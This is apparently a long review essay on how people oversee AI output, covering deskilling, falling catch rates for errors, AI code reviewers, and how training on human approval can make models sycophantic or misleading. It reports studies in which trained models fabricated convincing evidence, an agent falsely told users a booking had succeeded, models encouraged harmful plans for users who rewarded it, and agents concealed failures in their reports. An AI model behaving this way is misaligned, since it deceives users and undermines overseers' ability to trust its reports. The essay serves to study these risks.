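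Other experiments found that AI improved learning. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in class. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. The contrast with the Turkish students may be partly because a finished letter is a model to imitate, whereas the answer to a maths problem teaches little to someone who skips the working.

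*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), which also models skill loss mathematically, notes that the measured effects vary between users. How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Unfortunately, a coding agent at work is usually set up like plain GPT-4, to deliver the finished answer, because that is what its user is paying for.

### Losing a skill already learned

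The main evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

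The doctors were treating real patients, and a missed adenoma is a serious error. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, and busier doctors may find less. Even in the examinations that used the AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived. Earlier trials had generally found that such software raises detection, so this lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well, and that lost skill accounts for only part of the 21% drop.

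In an older comparison from aviation, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Schooler and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator without their usual automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step, or recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

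Park and colleagues report that 38% of the pilots failed basic tests of awareness, and treat this as a 38% decline in skill, which assumes that nearly all of them would once have passed. The study had no test results from before their years of automated flying, and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The sample was also small, with six of 16 pilots failing. The contrast between manual skill and judgement is more useful, because supervising an AI agent mainly requires judgement.

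A widely reported brain study is weaker evidence that using AI erodes skills than its publicity suggested. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked, was lowest in the ChatGPT group. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study as initial evidence that using AI has cognitive drawbacks. But lower connectivity during an easier task need not mean that people have lost any ability.

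A fourth session came closer to testing for a lasting effect. People who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and again showed weaker connectivity than the group that had written unaided throughout. However, only 18 people took part, and half of them were switching from unaided writing to ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the comparison group had already practised it three times.

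### Doing a task and checking it

Even a well-established loss of skill would not show that people had become worse at checking, because checking is often easier than doing. Most people can tell that a chair wobbles without being able to build one, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works without being able to write it. A reviewer might therefore forget a good deal and still catch most faults. The exceptions are faults that no test covers, such as the missing check on the web form. To notice that the check is missing, the programmer has to think of what a stranger might type into the form, which takes much the same knowledge as writing the check.

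Only a few of the studies measured error detection directly. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code. This is the best evidence so far that AI use can weaken the skill that review depends on, but it comes from 52 people learning one library in a short session. The pilots had to recognise failed instruments, but their study had no comparison group. Looking for adenomas is a form of detection, but the endoscopists were not tested on whether they noticed adenomas the AI had missed. The Turkish exam and the essay study did not test error detection.

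Shaw and Nave, Jones and colleagues, and Anthropic's test with planted commands all measured whether people accepted something wrong. None of them lasted long enough for a skill to fade, and the studies that asked people to catch an AI's errors took only a single session. The studies that could have detected a loss of skill over time did not include that task. No study yet shows that using AI for months makes people worse at catching its mistakes when they are trying to.

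The puzzle experiments offer some indirect evidence on whether people accept wrong answers for lack of effort or lack of ability. Shaw and Nave found that people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, so the ability to solve problems and the ability to reject bad solutions seem to go together, at least on puzzles. But feedback and payments of twenty cents doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. Neither would restore a lost skill, so many of the people who accepted wrong answers must have been able to do better.

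In some accounts of professional work, the problem also seems to be a lack of effort rather than skill. Mitchell and colleagues review research showing that experienced developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, even though they may be able to read the code themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also describe experts as especially prone to overreliance slightly outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Such a developer never had the skill to check the code, and the agent makes it possible to work without it.

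An experiment could test whether agent users find fewer faults because they make less effort or because they have lost skill. Researchers would randomly assign programmers to work with or without an agent for six months, then give all of them code with known faults to review, paying half of each group well for every fault they found. If payment closed the gap between the groups, the agent users had been making less effort. If a gap remained, that would point to lost skill.

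### Will people adapt?

People have adapted to new tools before. Many learned which search results to distrust, and few now worry that calculators have made them slower at long division. The study by Jones and colleagues directly supports this point, since its students came to discount a bad adviser within four conversations. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants also hardly consulted the AI and were unaffected by its errors.

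The calculator is a poor guide to language models, however. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, usually where little is at stake. People could safely lose that skill because the calculator was almost never wrong. A language model makes mistakes across many kinds of work, and the skills it replaces include the critical reasoning that people need to judge whether to rely on it. This argument is about what could happen, and nobody has yet measured such a broad decline in skills.

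Search engines are a closer comparison, since their results are often wrong. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out one difference, which is that an agent's user must authorise actions. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest another. Their students adapted only when somebody told them the right answer straight after each conversation, but people mostly consult AI about things they do not already know. Even with that help, the students were bad at working out why an adviser was unreliable. Those whose adviser had been told to mislead them thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as misleading them.

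Programmers get some feedback of this kind, but it is uneven. Code that crashes usually does so within the day, and the programmer learns to watch for whatever caused it. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and by then few people will remember who approved it. Programmers who learn from experience will therefore get better at catching errors that quickly cause visible failures, but may keep approving errors that stay hidden.

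## Do errors become harder to find as models improve?

Better models make fewer mistakes, so people could check them less carefully and still let fewer mistakes through. Whether they do depends on three quantities: how often the model errs, what share of its errors the checker catches, and how much output there is. For N outputs, an error rate e and a catch rate c, the number of errors that slip through is

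N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose an older model gets 10% of its outputs wrong and its users catch 80% of the errors. Of every 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and 20 of those errors go unnoticed. A newer model gets only 2% wrong, but its errors are harder to spot and users catch just 30% of them. Of every 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong and 14 of those errors go unnoticed, so each output is less likely to contain an unnoticed error. But people give a better model more work. If they give it ten times as much, 140 errors go unnoticed instead of 20. The total exceeds the older model's once output grows by more than about 43%.

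A larger total isn't always worse, since the extra work may be useful and people doing it themselves would have made mistakes too. But the false approval rate in the example has risen from 20% to 70%, well past the 25% at which Cursor's simplified reward starts to encourage errors. If users approve everything that is right, an approval is now slightly more reliable than it was (98.6% correct instead of 97.8%), even though users also approve most of the errors that remain.

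### Why the remaining errors may be harder to see

Obvious mistakes tend to disappear first. An agent that runs its own tests can fix crashes before the programmer sees the code, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the tests miss. This alone can lower the catch rate, the share of errors that users catch. Suppose users catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If an older model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, they catch 80 of the 100. If a newer model makes 3 obvious errors and 17 subtle ones, they catch about 6 of the 20, or 31%. The catch rate has fallen by more than half, even though users are just as careful and the model makes slightly fewer subtle errors. A falling catch rate therefore does not show that people have become careless or that a model has learned to hide its mistakes, although training on human ratings might teach it to.

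Fluent writing removes another warning sign. In their paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluency and citations strongly shaped people's judgements of a model's answers and could mask factual errors. But models have written fluently for years, so fluency better explains why their errors are hard to see than why they would become harder to see with each new model.

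Rarity is a more likely reason for a decline. People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous images, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Judging doubtful images to be non-cancerous may have been sensible in some cases, because the experimenters had told the students the proportions, and a doubtful image is probably non-cancerous if nine in ten are. But this is a poor policy when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

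Adding more reviewers didn't help with these rare cells. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues likewise found that, at 10% prevalence, majority votes of seven people missed more cancerous cells than individuals did. The images were not AI output, and a reviewer reading code has more information than someone glancing at a cell. Still, if a model has a 2% error rate, its reviewer is looking for errors that are one-fifth as common as those cells.

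Agents also produce much more text to read than a single answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong result. Participants called the agent's record of its steps verbose and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer.

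The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

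Sometimes the record itself is wrong. One participant in the first study asked an agent to add food to an online order and believed the log when it showed three items added, but the cart held only two. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents that misstate what their tools returned or conceal failures in their reports. Omitting a failure may hide it better than describing it falsely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest for people to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as if there had been none.

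### Measuring what people catch

Few experiments have measured how well people detect a model's errors as it becomes more accurate. The closest is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024). Participants searched cluttered images for a perfectly formed T among similar shapes, while a simulated AI drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at one of six levels between 50% and 95%. The final analysis included 208 people.

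People searching images for a T did better overall with a more accurate AI. But when the AI boxed the wrong shape in an image with no T, people using the 95% accurate version missed the mistake more often than people using the 50% accurate version. This error was the easiest to catch, since they only had to look inside the box. When the AI failed to mark a T that was there, people found it less than 70% of the time at every level of AI accuracy, while people with no AI found about 74% of the Ts.

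Each person using the 95% version saw only two of the easy errors, so the estimate is rough. A follow-up with AI accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% found a similar downward trend, but it could have been due to chance. Matzen and colleagues kept the errors equally difficult at every accuracy level, which isolates the effect of errors becoming rarer but leaves out any change in the errors themselves. To measure the effect of that change, researchers would have to show reviewers real mistakes from an older and a newer language model at the same rate.

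In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared visible and hidden errors in code. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with an agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

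The programmers readily noticed the visible failures, though they couldn't submit their work until it passed the checks. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programmers could well catch a smaller share of defects at work, because two-thirds of the code in this experiment was faulty, and an error rate that high would make most programmers more careful than usual.

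Participants' extra care after a visible failure seems to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A better model does more correct work between visible failures, so it may give people fewer reminders to look closely. But the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. They did improve after the researchers showed them their results halfway through, from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but it is consistent with the finding by Jones and colleagues that people adapt when told what they got wrong.

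People can partly tell good advice from bad even on hard questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which a model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion did little better than those who adopted it (28.9% correct versus 22.0%). Spotting the model's error would therefore often not have been enough to fix it.

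### More work than reviewers can read

The amount of output is easier to measure than the share of errors caught. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 code changes a month to 44.3, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own adoption and use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

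The number of code changes at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If all these figures start from the same months, about nine times as many changes went without human review. As human review declined, the share of changes reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers had less attention to give to all changes, and they were not especially lenient towards AI-written code, which drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes. Human review seems to have declined in AI developers' public code too, where *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per line had fallen to less than half their early-2024 rate.

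Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers usually undo code quickly when it breaks something important. According to estimates by He and colleagues, reversals per developer still rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so the count went up even though the rate improved, as in the example with 140 errors.

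A revert rate also depends on whether people notice faults. Out of every 1,000 approved changes, developers would revert 5 if 10 were faulty and they caught half, or if 20 were faulty and they caught a quarter. A flat revert rate could mean that quality held steady, or that faults doubled while people became half as likely to find them. The rate also excludes faults that developers patch without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old code or new. They found no sign that developers had to fix bugs unusually often soon after an AI-written change. A better test would have specialists search random samples of approved changes from before and after the increase for faults, with equal care.

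Academic reviewers face a similar increase in volume. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains its response to AI-written papers in *Explaining the New Policies*. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even though the committee had limited each author to five. With only one reviewer per paper, each of the committee's 99 members would have about 17 papers to review.

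The number of submissions does not measure how many contain errors, and the committee worries at least as much about mediocre papers and authors who cannot explain their own results. The first person to check a proof is normally an author who understands it. If the author has not followed the argument, reviewers can take less for granted in each paper, and they also have more papers to read. The committee now requires a video of an author explaining the work. It also allows reviewers to use AI to check whether results are correct, provided they still make their own judgement.

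### Using AI to check AI

AI reviewers read faster than people, do not tire, and are getting better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had since found. The reviewers were not told about the bugs. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had identified 47.7%.

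If an AI reviewer caught that share of the newer model's errors in the opening example, fewer than 6 errors per 1,000 outputs would slip through, instead of 14. With ten times the output, about 56 would slip through, which is still more than the original 20. But output would have to grow about 3.6-fold, rather than 1.4-fold, before the total exceeded 20. So catch rates need not fall as models improve, if the checkers improve too.

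Half of the bugs in the test were ones that the original human reviewers had missed, and Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of those. It caught 79.6% of the other half, which the reviewers had found, so it missed about a fifth of what people caught. Together, the reviewers and the model caught 82.1% of all the bugs, but the test's design fixed the reviewers' share at half. The test also excludes bugs that nobody has ever found, which matter most to this question.

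AI reviewers did much worse on private company code. The models could not have seen this code in training, and more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find. The reviewers also struggled with large, mixed changes. Some accepted misleading descriptions or comments in the code they were reviewing, so a persuasive account of the work can mislead AI reviewers as well as human ones.

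Results on scientific papers are similar. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and about one in six of the problems it reported in other papers was not a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of subtle planted errors, while two open models tuned for reviewing machine learning papers caught almost none, even in their own field. An AI review therefore guarantees little unless someone has measured what the reviewer catches.

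AI reviewers also have weaknesses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models judging clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information, and five kinds of remedy failed to fix this. The paper cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, but were about as good at catching omissions as other mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), elaborate records of an agent's work led some models checking it to reject correct work rather than miss errors. The evidence of any error was always in view in that experiment, but it seldom is in a long task.

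Another approach is for AI to help people judge. In debate, models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested a simple version in which people had to consider one model's arguments for both possible answers, and a separate method in which the model guided their research into its own claims. It concludes that it is "non-trivial" to give meaningful help to people who know a system is usually right. Yang and colleagues cite a result from code review, where expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

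A second AI checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% do, as many as with one checker. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also found more overlap between models from the same developer. Both papers studied answers to test questions, where two accurate models may pick the same wrong option because it is the most tempting. They did not measure how often today's models overlook the same bug.

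A model can also find mistakes in its own work when asked to review it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. But all the code was flawed, so a model that flagged every piece would have scored 100%. The researchers also told the models what kind of flaw to look for, which a busy programmer may not think to do.

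*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, but acknowledges that a model may fail to flag the kind of flaw it tends to write. It proposes using several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models, that must all approve a change before it goes through. Three reviewers that each catch 70% of errors would together miss only 2.7% if their misses were unrelated, but different models may not be independent enough to come close to that. Running the code relies less on any model's judgement. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns, and spent most of the others reading and searching.

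## Can training on human approval teach a model to mislead?

A model's remaining errors can become harder to spot simply because the obvious ones disappear first. Training on human approval might make them even harder to spot by rewarding the model for whatever leads people to accept its errors. This is the last step in the feedback loop, where weak checking shapes the next model.

### From ratings to rewards

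When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the record shows which one won, but not why. Developers usually fit the reward model to many such choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the formula gives the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

When two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. When one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. Fitting the reward model works backward from raters' choices to rewards. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user over ones that correct them 73% of the time, the reward model learns to give agreement one extra unit of reward, even where the user is wrong.

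The last step of training makes high-reward responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this step. In that ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

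Suppose a user states a false belief. The original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and raters' preferences give agreement 1 more unit of reward than correction. At a training pressure of β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by about 2.72, which gives 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement against 0.70 for correction. Agreement rises to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.70), or 54%. If the raters' preferences stay the same but the training pressure increases to β = 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and agreement rises to 76%.

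More generally, the change in how often a behaviour occurs is

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

Here A is 1 for a response that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of exp(βr). Both the covariance and the average are over the original model's responses. Since Z is always positive, agreement with false beliefs rises exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight exp(βr). In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36 and Z is 1.52, which gives the rise of 24 percentage points. The shift will be small if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, because the factor that is 0.3 × 0.7 here would then be close to zero.

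Agreement can fall as training pressure (β) increases, even if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 and corrections earn 0, except for one correction in a hundred that is clear enough to earn 3. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 49% at β = 1 but is only 39% at β = 2 and 9% at β = 3, because strong pressure favours the few excellent corrections. Training harder on the same ratings can therefore reduce sycophancy, provided that the model can already write a correction that raters like much better than flattery. Real training only approximates this, since the theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation.

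### What raters and reward models favour

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement, but the preference has to come from the ratings. According to Shapira and colleagues, if the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when raters' log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one average above zero. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer and the chance that they prefer the correcting one. Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons without giving agreement a higher average reward, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

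Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but if it is true, users' clicks are a riskier approval signal than hired raters' judgements.

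One paper tested three public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. In one question, the user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The accurate answers therefore scored higher on most questions, so the bias towards agreement was weaker than the paper's title might suggest.

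The direction of the bias predicted the effect of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement earned a higher reward and reduced it on the others. A public model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it. But the instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assured answers, and the reward models may have rewarded that style rather than the agreement. The largest reward model had only about 7 billion parameters, so commercial ones may behave differently.

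A bias can grow even when raters don't share it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, first trained a small model to give two kinds of answer to certain prompts: good answers that mentioned "AI", and worse ones that didn't. They then used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters to rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time. Yet RLHF raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, because the better answers contained it and the reward model could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of quality.

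People labelled the answers much as GPT-4.1 did. In 36% of the human-labelled pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, compared with 1% where only the rejected answer did. Choosing the highest-reward answer from several also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between quality and the bias, the bias stopped growing.

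They built that link on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such links arise on their own. One could plausibly arise between confidence and quality, though. If a model's better answers also tend to be more confident, a reward model may learn to reward confidence as well as quality, and training would then make the wrong answers more confident too.

### The experiment with human evaluators

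*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show this effect on real people. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge each model's output from before and after training. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

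Training raised approval in all three settings, while correctness barely increased.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

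In the paper, the false approval rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programs after the models were trained. Reduced effort by evaluators does not explain the rises, because they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One faulty program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

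Wen and colleagues rewarded the program-writing model for passing the two easiest tests, not for human approval directly, because they had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They chose this substitute after noticing that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. In a separate run they rewarded actual correctness, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggested that the imperfect reward had taught the models to mislead.

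### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but found serious faults in the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after about 482. Based on GPT-4o's reading of the shortened passages, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the text needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage.

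The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the main thing left to learn was how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models settled on either A or B and gave that option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They repaired one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

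Chandna and colleagues then kept the new model and prompts but put the missing-text faults back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage made a large difference to what the model could learn. Unlike in the original, however, accuracy did not fall while the reward rose. The change of model or prompts therefore explains part of the contrast, but the researchers did not separate the effects of the two.

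They also did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more of the repaired model's errors. They did not retrain with the reward model built for the reading task either, although it also failed to take the passage into account. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Nobody has repeated that experiment with the faults fixed.

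The original authors replied that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still have this problem. They had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by their claim to have shown unintended deception, but accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable.

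The comparison with hurried people is reasonable up to a point, but someone with three minutes can look up at least one quotation, which a judge without the passage cannot do. The paper also presented its training as standard practice and did not discuss these restrictions. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the full passage. This supports a narrower conclusion, that training against a judge that cannot see the evidence can produce arguments that also fool people who can see it but have little time. This is relevant to coding agents, because a programmer who approves a change from its summary is also judging without the evidence. In the repaired setting, where the model could find the answer and the judge could check it, training made the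 model more accurate.

Even if the repaired model's errors were more convincing, people might accept fewer of them in total. If evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, as in the original study, then at 72% accuracy they would accept about 20 wrong answers for every 100 answers the model gave. Before training, at 49% accuracy and a false approval rate of 46.7%, they would have accepted about 24.

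### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback (OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case). Carroll had also helped lead an experiment on the subject, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

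In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. Before this training, the model had been safety-trained and rarely did either.

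Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their description and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Shapira and colleagues' formula helps explain why the other 98% of users didn't prevent this. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a prompt reveals what kind of person is asking, that person's likely reaction determines the reward.

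User feedback is riskier to train on than the judgements of hired raters. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot may have a user's whole history, so it could learn to tailor its tricks to that user.

Safeguards only partly worked. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Without any safeguards, scores on those tests often didn't change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

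The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would. The booking result depends least on this instruction, because it only requires users to give feedback before they discover the error. A programmer who approves a change with a hidden security hole is in the same position. But the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, and a real customer without a ticket would soon complain. If the developer also trained the model on later complaints, lying would bring less reward.

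El and Zou (2025) later found a similar pattern in other settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing 14.0%; votes rose 4.9% and disinformation 22.3%; engagement rose 7.5% and disinformation 188.6%. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so the largest could start from a small base, and here too the audiences were simulated.

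### Tired, strained and assisted raters

For the loop to continue, ratings would have to get worse as people rely more on AI. Carelessness alone may not be enough to sustain it. Suppose attentive raters prefer a correct answer to a fluent but wrong one 80% of the time. The correct answer then gets about 1.4 more units of reward. If half of the ratings come from tired people who pick at random, the average preference falls to 65% and the lead to about 0.6, so training still favours the correct answer, but less strongly. If the tired raters instead pick the fluent answer 80% of the time, the lead disappears when they supply half of the ratings, and training favours the wrong answer when they supply more than half.

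This applies to comparisons between two answers. If a user instead carelessly approves a single wrong suggestion, the click directly raises the reward for that suggestion, as in Cursor's simplified scheme.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, similarly distinguish random errors, which average out over many ratings, from a shared shift, which does not. They suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If 20% of ratings came from people in this state, and their preference for such answers rose by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would rise from 50% to 53%. That gives a difference in reward of only 0.12. Under the formula above, this difference would raise the rate of a behaviour from 30% to 33% at β = 1, but to 59% at β = 10.

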